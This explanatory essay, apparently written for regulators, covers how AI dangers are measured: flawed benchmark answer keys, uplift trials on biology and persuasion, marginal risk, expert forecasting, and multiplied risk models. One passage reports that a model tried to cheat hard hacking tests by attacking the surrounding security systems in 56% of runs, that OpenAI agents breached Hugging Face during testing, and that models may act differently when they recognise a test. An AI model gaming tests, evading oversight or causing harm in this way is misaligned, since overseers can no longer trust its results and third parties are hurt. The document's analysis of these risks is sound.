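A well-chosen test can still have errors in its answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic checks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to do such work was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in the company's framework at the time.

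OpenAI had three experts review each problem in SWE-bench Verified. Yet its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions. In one case, they required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

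That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best models had already scored 80.9%, so the apparent slowdown in progress may partly have been because few solvable problems were left.

The audit also found an error that makes scores too high. All three models that OpenAI probed, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could recite some of the original solutions or details of the problem text from memory. The problems and their solutions are public, so the models must have seen them in training. There is no reason to expect the effect of memorized answers to cancel out that of faulty checks, which make scores too low.

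OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have checks that are too strict, while others have checks so loose that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI's automated review, which included human verification, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a separate group of software engineers flagged 249, so the error rate is itself uncertain.

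Even mathematics benchmarks, whose answers are either right or wrong, can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organization. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42% of the collection, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

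Neither benchmark tests for danger, but there is little reason to think that tests of danger have fewer mistakes. Testers often keep those tests secret to avoid helping attackers or letting the answers leak into training data, but this also means that fewer people can find the errors. A regulator could reasonably ask for an independent audit of any benchmark before a legal duty depends on its score.

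### Scores that are too low or too high

Even a test without errors gives too low a score if the testers do not bring out the model's full ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how, in February 2026, Epoch improved the software through which models work on the problems and changed the limits on how much they could read and write. Scores rose significantly even though the models had not changed, so the earlier scores had understated what they could do.

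AISI deliberately understates models' ability in one of its measurements. It estimates how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than either trend predicted.

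To compare models over time, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what it allowed in The Last Ones. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this limit, and also solved the sixth every time when the limit was removed. Capped scores are useful for measuring trends, but a well-funded attacker would not accept such a limit. A regulator who wants to know the worst a model can do needs a test run with at least as much effort as a serious attacker would put in.

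The same tasks also show *saturation*, which occurs when a test becomes too easy for the models taking it. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the limit, so a more capable model could not score higher on them. AISI says that without the limit, the models would succeed so often that it could not calculate the measure. AISI is now building harder tests with active defenders.

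Saturation makes score thresholds less useful in laws and company frameworks, which tend to last longer than benchmarks. If a law in 2025 had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 90% on AISI's tasks, every leading model would soon have exceeded that threshold. The score would then no longer have helped the regulator decide which of them needed the most attention.

A further weakness of tests of how a model tends to behave is that models that recognize a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around the test. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI cautioned in a later update to its system card that an absence of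 observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable across settings.

### Capability is not harm

Critics of rules based on capability evaluations can accept the scores and still object that a capability is not a harm. A locksmith's ability to break into houses is not evidence of burglary. Before a model's hacking ability hurts anybody, someone has to want to use it, get access to it and find a target whose defenses fail. People can already break into weakly defended networks without AI, so some of the harm would have happened anyway.

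The same skill can also prevent harm. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws Astra found during its benchmark test to the software's maintainers so that they can fix them. A test of whether a model can find flaws does not show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

Supporters of such rules reply that capability is the only evidence available before a release, because nobody outside the company has used the model yet and so no users have been injured. A regulator who requires evidence of injuries has to let the release happen first. If anyone can download the model, the developer cannot take it back afterward.

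This reply is mostly right, though "only" is too strong. A developer can run trials with people before release, and its model can cause an incident during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. That breach also weakens one part of the objection, because no person had decided to attack the site. A regulator can't assume that a model that can act by itself will cause no harm without a malicious user.

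The critics should also welcome capability evaluations in one respect, because they can give a regulator good reason to leave a model alone. If a harm requires a certain capability and the model fails a thorough test for it, that is good evidence that the model will not cause that harm. If the model passes, the regulator still needs some estimate of how likely the other conditions for the harm are, and some evidence of the model's marginal risk.

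## Trials that measure what AI adds to human ability

A model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge and still add little danger if the people who would misuse it can already get the same help elsewhere. To measure how much it adds, researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use *marginal risk* to mean the additional risk that society faces because of a technology, compared with a reference point such as web search. They were writing about open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the idea applies to any model. Their analysis has six steps, and one of their examples is fake sexual images of real people:

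1. *The threat.* Individuals and online groups make such images of people they know or of public figures.
2. *The existing risk.* People had long done this with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older software to make more than 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. *The existing defenses.* Social media platforms can take the images down.
4. *The evidence of added risk.* Users can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, after which people with no technical skill can use it. Several real cases had already harmed someone.
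5. *The ease of defending against the added risk.* It is hard, because many of these models can run on a phone and nobody can recall them.
6. *Uncertainty and assumptions.* Moderation by the large platforms may only push the images onto small or encrypted ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here. They judged it to be low for automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. But they noted that this assumed the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. Given what Mythos Preview and Astra could do by 2026, that assumption needs checking again.

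### How an uplift trial works

Early skeptics of biological risk from AI argued that terrorists could learn nothing from a chatbot that they couldn't find with a search engine. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, replies that getting a complete answer to one question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing.

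An *uplift trial* can test whether an AI model helps people do a task better than they could with the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use both the model and the internet, while a control group uses only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task. The researchers state in advance which outcome they will count, because if they could choose among 20 outcomes afterward, one would probably look impressive by luck. They then compare the groups' success rates.

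Researchers can report the comparison as a difference or a ratio. If 1% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group succeed, the difference is 2 percentage points and the ratio is 3. If 50% and 52% succeed, the difference is the same but the ratio is 1.04. A regulator needs both numbers, because a tripled chance of success may still be very small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word does not specify how researchers ran a study, what quantity they estimated or whether AI improved or worsened people's performance.

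The first trials on biological weapons tested planning on paper. In 2024 RAND, a research organization, compared 15 small teams, some with a language model and the web and others with only the web, and found no significant difference. OpenAI also found no significant difference that year. By 2025 the results had begun to change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists, among past studies, a controlled trial with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for its smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

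Novices have improved even more on written problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Making a virus also takes hands-on work, which these studies did not test.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use the internet with all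 known AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search results.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

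Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did slightly worse, at 0.79 times the internet group's rate, but one or two people account for the whole difference.

The AI group did better on other measures. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.

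These were some of the same models that had outscored virologists on written tests. One reason they did not help more is that they made mistakes a novice could not spot. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND later analyzed the participants' conversations and also found frequent incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

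### What the trial could have detected

Few people in either group succeeded, so this trial had too few participants to show that AI does not help novices make viruses.

With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the test the researchers had chosen. That is a success rate of 16.9%, more than two and a half times the internet group's. Even if AI had truly raised the success rate that much, the AI group would often have had only 11 or 12 successes by chance. The trial would have had an 80% chance of a significant result only if AI raised the true success rate to about 20%, three times the rate without it.

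The trial would usually have missed smaller effects. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the *odds* of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an increase of 1.4 times with 80% probability would take about 1,300 people in each group, roughly 17 times as many as took part.

The researchers had planned for this, but on the assumption that far more people would succeed. So had the subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters who predicted the result:

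| Completed the core tasks | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it, but a fivefold increase is very unlikely. The trial is consistent with the forecasters' view that AI would roughly double novices' chances, since their ratio of 2.3 is inside this interval. However, their prediction that 27% of novices with AI would succeed was too high, because the upper limit for that figure is about 13%. The low success rates in both groups can reassure a regulator more than the comparison between the groups.

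Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial because completion rates were low, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered. The result would satisfy a regulator that asked only whether AI was more likely than not to help, but not one that required statistical significance.

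### A trial with a measurable effect on behavior

Trials can detect smaller effects when the outcome is common and participants are cheap to recruit, as in studies of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI model or a person. In the first three, the AI models changed participants' opinions on British policy more than ordinary people, professional canvassers or elite competitive debaters did.

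The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, or with an AI model about an unrelated topic. Participants could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. The 14.7 pence difference has a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

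Unlike in an uplift trial, the AI model replaced the human persuader instead of helping one. Its marginal effect depends on what would have happened without it. The model adds 14.7 pence per person if a charity would otherwise have hired canvassers, and 21.3 pence if nobody would otherwise have asked for money.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. In an experiment on opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to a debater's message length and speed, and the models lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The models' advantage may not carry over to a conversation on a doorstep, where a model cannot send 300 words in under a second.

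The effect also faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave the same people another £1 to keep or donate, and detected no remaining effect from either the canvassers or Claude. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale after five to ten months. This is more reassuring to a regulator worried about attempts to change a country's politics, which need opinions to stay changed, than to one worried about fraud, where the victim only has to pay once.

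The experiment shows that AI models can influence real decisions about money, though giving a few pence to Save the Children is not itself a harm. It does not show that the models could persuade people to hand over their savings.

### From the trial to a real attack

The results of a laboratory trial arrive late. The Hong trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. A researcher who helped run it notes that four new frontier models came out while it was under way (METR, 2026). The models tested were at least six months old when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

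The same researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. This could work for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because the developer can tighten the safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, but it would not work for an open model that people have already downloaded.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. In its 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a planning trial with 33 biologists who had doctorates. Those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a significant difference, although none of the plans was fully workable. Laboratory trials of skilled people are harder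 to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

For ethical reasons, researchers must use safe substitutes for the real task, and the results can overstate or understate the risk. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to obtain. But the participants had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help and could not use AI outside working hours. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that getting information from a model is one small step toward an attack, and that researchers rely on "snapshots" because the whole path is so hard to test.

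For the same reason, a given uplift does not raise the risk of an attack by the same factor. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the chance of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold uplift.

### The moving baseline

Critics of marginal risk object that its baseline changes with each release. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 20% compared with the model before it. A trial comparing the two would need thousands of participants to detect the difference, so every developer could run a smaller trial and truthfully report no significant added risk. After ten releases, the chance of success would be about six times as high.

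In a trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection asked 20 people to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared Reflection's own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an open model that was already available, rather than with the internet alone. The difference was not significant, and Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But comparing two models cannot show this by itself, because it does not measure how people would have done without either. Reflection could support the conclusion in another way, for instance by showing that all the plans would have failed.

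*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also warns that a comparison at release does not show how much harm may follow, because users can later modify the model and weaken its safeguards.

Even a baseline of internet access changes over time. Ordinary searches now include AI summaries, so Hong and colleagues had to block them to create a group without AI. If future researchers leave the summaries in, any help the summaries give will count as part of the existing risk.

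Defenders of measuring marginal risk reply that without a baseline, people will blame AI for dangers that existed before it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, four novices completed the core steps of making a virus with a chatbot's help, and five did so without one. If the researchers had studied only the AI group, their result would have sounded alarming. If a danger exists without AI, restricting chatbots will not remove it, and a government might do better to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

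The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer considering whether to release another model can reasonably compare it with those already available, because Kimi K3 would still be available if the developer withheld its own model. A legislature sets rules for all developers, including for models not yet released, so it also needs to know how much successive models have raised the risk in total. This requires a fixed baseline, such as the 6.6% of novices who succeeded without AI in 2025. Later trials can use that figure only if they keep the same tasks and recruit similar people.

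## Forecasting catastrophes that have never happened

A laboratory trial can measure how often novices complete the steps of making a virus, but a regulator also wants to know how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is. No such epidemic is known to have happened, so regulators can't estimate the likelihood by counting past cases. The available evidence is a short record of years without one, the judgment of professional forecasters and subject experts, and models that break a catastrophe into smaller events.

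### What quiet years prove

Suppose that an AI catastrophe has the same chance, *p*, of happening every year, and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high *p* makes a long quiet period unlikely. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as ruled out at 95% confidence if it would produce such a quiet record less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so:

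**upper limit on the yearly chance = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by the end of 2026 people had been using capable chatbots for about four years. If no catastrophe occurred in that time, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 53%, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/4)).

When *n* is large, the limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for short records:

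| Quiet years | Exact limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

(The limit for ten years is a little lower than the 31% given earlier for ten failed hacking attempts, because that interval kept half of its 5% for errors in the other direction.)

A regulator would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1%. Counting conversations instead of years does not help. If people had a trillion conversations with chatbots over four years without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the risk would be three catastrophes per trillion conversations. At 250 billion conversations a year, that limit allows 0.75 expected catastrophes a year, or a 53% chance of at least one, which is the same limit as when counting by year.

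The 53% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The same record is compatible with a yearly chance of one in a billion, and it barely helps distinguish between small probabilities. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99.96% if it is 0.01%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should now be 51% confident in the lower one.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the risk is constant, since the models of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. If the risk had doubled every year, the same four years without an event would be compatible with an 87% chance of one in the last year. The years may not be independent either, because one attack could inspire others or prompt governments to prevent more. The calculation also assumes that people would recognize the event, but an AI-assisted outbreak might look natural.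 The method fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to record it.

Forecasters can sometimes estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe by extrapolating from smaller events. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they have observed thousands of small ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal doubts that this method would work for AI, because there have been too few deaths from AI to establish a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

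### How forecasters arrive at a number

Without a useful record, researchers use *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking people for their judgments. In one common version, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert studies the same material and privately writes down a probability. The experts then see and discuss each other's answers before privately giving revised estimates, which the organizers combine. The discussion is meant to let experts share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently, not to make them agree.

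How the organizers combine the experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of some disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is about 2.3%, nearly all of which comes from the fifth expert. Organizers often report the median because a single extreme answer cannot move it far. But if only the fifth expert understands the danger, using the median discards the most important information.

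A *forecasting tournament* scores people's forecasts once the outcomes are known. Under a common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 20% gets 0.64. With scores from many questions, organizers can identify the people who forecast consistently well. Researchers call the best of them *superforecasters*, although their records mostly concern events no more than two years ahead.

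Scoring forecasts against outcomes works badly for rare and distant events. If a catastrophe does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gave it 0.01% gets a penalty 10,000 times smaller. Both penalties are too small to matter next to the scores for ordinary questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit such risks badly, since feedback is slow and there are few good proxies for the long-run outcome. One substitute is to reward people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This encourages them to take the question seriously, but forecasters can predict each other's answers well and still all be wrong about the risk.

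### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They estimated the chances of various disasters by 2100, and could earn money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

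The institute published the main results in 2023 in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The last row comes from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a later post about the tournament.

| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
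| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 1% | 0.01% |

The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe but by a factor of 100 on extinction from an engineered pathogen. After four months of discussion, few people had changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to reconcile with people calmly weighing evidence. It makes more sense if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, about events too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

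The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been the ones who already found the subject important.

The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of who answers it. According to a reader of the report, members of the public in a related survey gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when answering in odds ("1 in …") than in percentages. The odds version seems to have included examples of very unlikely events, which could explain part of the drop. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities,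 but even a hundredth of the effect seen in the public would be larger than any gap in the table.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 study, covers 38 questions that had been settled by the middle of that year and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' lower estimates just because of their past records. It doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either, since people can be equally good at predicting 2025 and still differ greatly in how well they predict 2100.

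### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

Epidemics are easier to forecast than extinction, because diseases have killed 100,000 people many times. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the chance that humans would cause such an epidemic in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. It then asked how their answers would change in particular situations:

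| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are a requirement that developers keep frontier model weights private, protection against prompts meant to bypass the models' restrictions, and laws requiring synthetic DNA sellers to check customers and orders.

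Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the conditional forecast was sound, the experts should then have raised their estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make this adjustment. After August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a study of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. It asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the same kind of outbreak in 2028. Their median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Most of them had not taken part in the first study, which may explain some of the gap between 0.3% and 1.5%. The experts in the first study may also have imagined that an AI able to pass the virology test would be much more dangerous in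 every other respect. Once a real model had passed the test and no epidemic followed, the same result may have seemed less alarming. In either case, a regulator should not treat the 1.5% as a known effect of passing the test.

The forecasters' answers also differed widely. A quarter of the 77 put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. When they learned that AI had not significantly helped the novices, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. A good experiment can apparently influence people who disagree about catastrophe, even though four months of argument in 2022 did not.

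Knowledge of the subject did not make people better at predicting the trial's result. The median virologist expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed and the median superforecaster expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. Only 17 virologists made forecasts, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

### The 2026 panel

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to a summary of its launch, the panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute reports their estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. In 2022, superforecasters were less worried than experts, but that question was about a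 far larger disaster.

If the risk were constant, these estimates would mean a chance of about 4% or 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of going four years without a catastrophe would still be more than 80%, so the lack of one since 2022 is little reason to think the panel is wrong.

Evidence about AI progress is accumulating more quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, as happened with the virology test. But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A regulator who multiplied every risk estimate by some factor to correct for past underestimates would be assuming that test scores and harm rise together, although forecasters have so far erred in opposite directions on the two.

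Some of the panel's questions are hard to interpret because nobody can observe the answer directly. For example, the institute asked what share of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone might be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected (see the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*).

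Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have a similar difficulty. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked panelists when they expected AGI. Researchers disagree about what the term means, and even with a fixed definition it can be hard to tell whether a system meets it.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Asking for the probability of a whole catastrophe leaves each expert to imagine how it would happen. Risk modelers instead describe a particular path to harm, estimate each part separately and multiply. For cyberattacks, SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses four factors:

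**expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

An attack has several stages, so its chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. Suppose 100 criminal groups each try to break into large companies five times a year. They get in with a fake email 40% of the time. Once in, they install working malware 25% of the time, and once it is installed, they steal something 50% of the time. The chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5%, so 25 of the 500 attempts each year succeed. At $10 million each, the expected damage is $250 million a year.

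The model can then show what a more capable AI system would change. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues looked only at the malware stage. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group without AI succeeds at this stage 25% of the time. They then showed the experts five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles. The fastest human team on each task took between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve it. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI model could solve.

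The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the best models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve all the puzzles. At 65%, the expected damage in the example would rise from $250 million to $650 million. Models have improved greatly since then. In 2026, Mythos Preview took over a simulated network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours, so the 40% to 65% range is probably now more relevant than the lower one.

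The range is wide partly because the experts had split into two discussion groups that reached different conclusions. One group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought the puzzles were too tidy to resemble real malware development, where many connected problems arise at once. More puzzles would not resolve this disagreement about whether the benchmark is valid, but an uplift trial with real malware tasks in a closed network might. Only seven people answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misread the question, so the percentages deserve little weight.

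Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the approach to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). For each attack, they used past cases and intelligence on real attackers to estimate the damage without AI, then estimated how each factor would change as AI models solved harder tasks. Nine human experts estimated these changes for one of the attacks. The workload is a serious obstacle because a risk model may have tens of factors, each needing an estimate for five levels of capability (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). For the other eight attacks, the researchers simulated experts using language models, and a human expert looked for implausible answers.

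In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI raised the expected damage. It did so through all four factors and did not consistently help amateurs more than professionals. A test of whether a model can break into a network therefore misses part of the risk, since AI could also let the same criminals attack more often. The experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts than about the chances of success, which cannot go above 100%. The language models' probability estimates were mostly similar to the human experts', but their estimates for the other factors showed smaller increases and were given with more confidence. It is impossible to tell without outcomes to compare whether the models were better calibrated or just repeating a cautious consensus.

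Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. They hope that publishing the figures will let critics say which number they reject.

### How uncertainty compounds

Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps in a given year, each with a probability of about 10% once the earlier ones have happened. The estimated probability of the catastrophe that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Now suppose each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three, so each step's true probability is probably between 3.3% and 30%.

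If all four estimates are three times too high, the true answer is one in 810,000. If they are all three times too low, it is one in 123. Errors in unrelated estimates will usually cancel to some extent, but an expert who is too pessimistic about one step may be too pessimistic about all of them. The table treats the ranges for each step as 95% intervals, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale:

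| Errors in the four steps | Middle estimate | 95% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 90,000 to 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 5,300 |
| All the same | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 810,000 to 1 in 123 | 1 in 810 |

The mean is higher than the middle estimate because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones. In the second row it is 12 times as high, although the best guess for every step is the same as before. SaferAI handles this with *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty in the total if the ranges reflect the real uncertainty in each factor and the simulation accounts for how errors are related.

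Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, thinks the mean is misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. His model gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from AI that has escaped control, and he prefers to report that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. A regulator trying to minimize expected deaths would still need the mean, because most of the expected deaths come from the unlikely cases in which the risk is high.

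Models built from steps can also be wrong in ways that a range of estimates doesn't capture. They leave out paths that nobody thought of, which makes the total too low. Modelers can also forget that people who succeed at one step are more likely to succeed at the next. Suppose half of all groups are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. Each step has an average success rate of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the skilled groups succeed at both steps 81% of the time and the rest 1% of the time, so the true figure is 41%.

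### The case against using these probabilities

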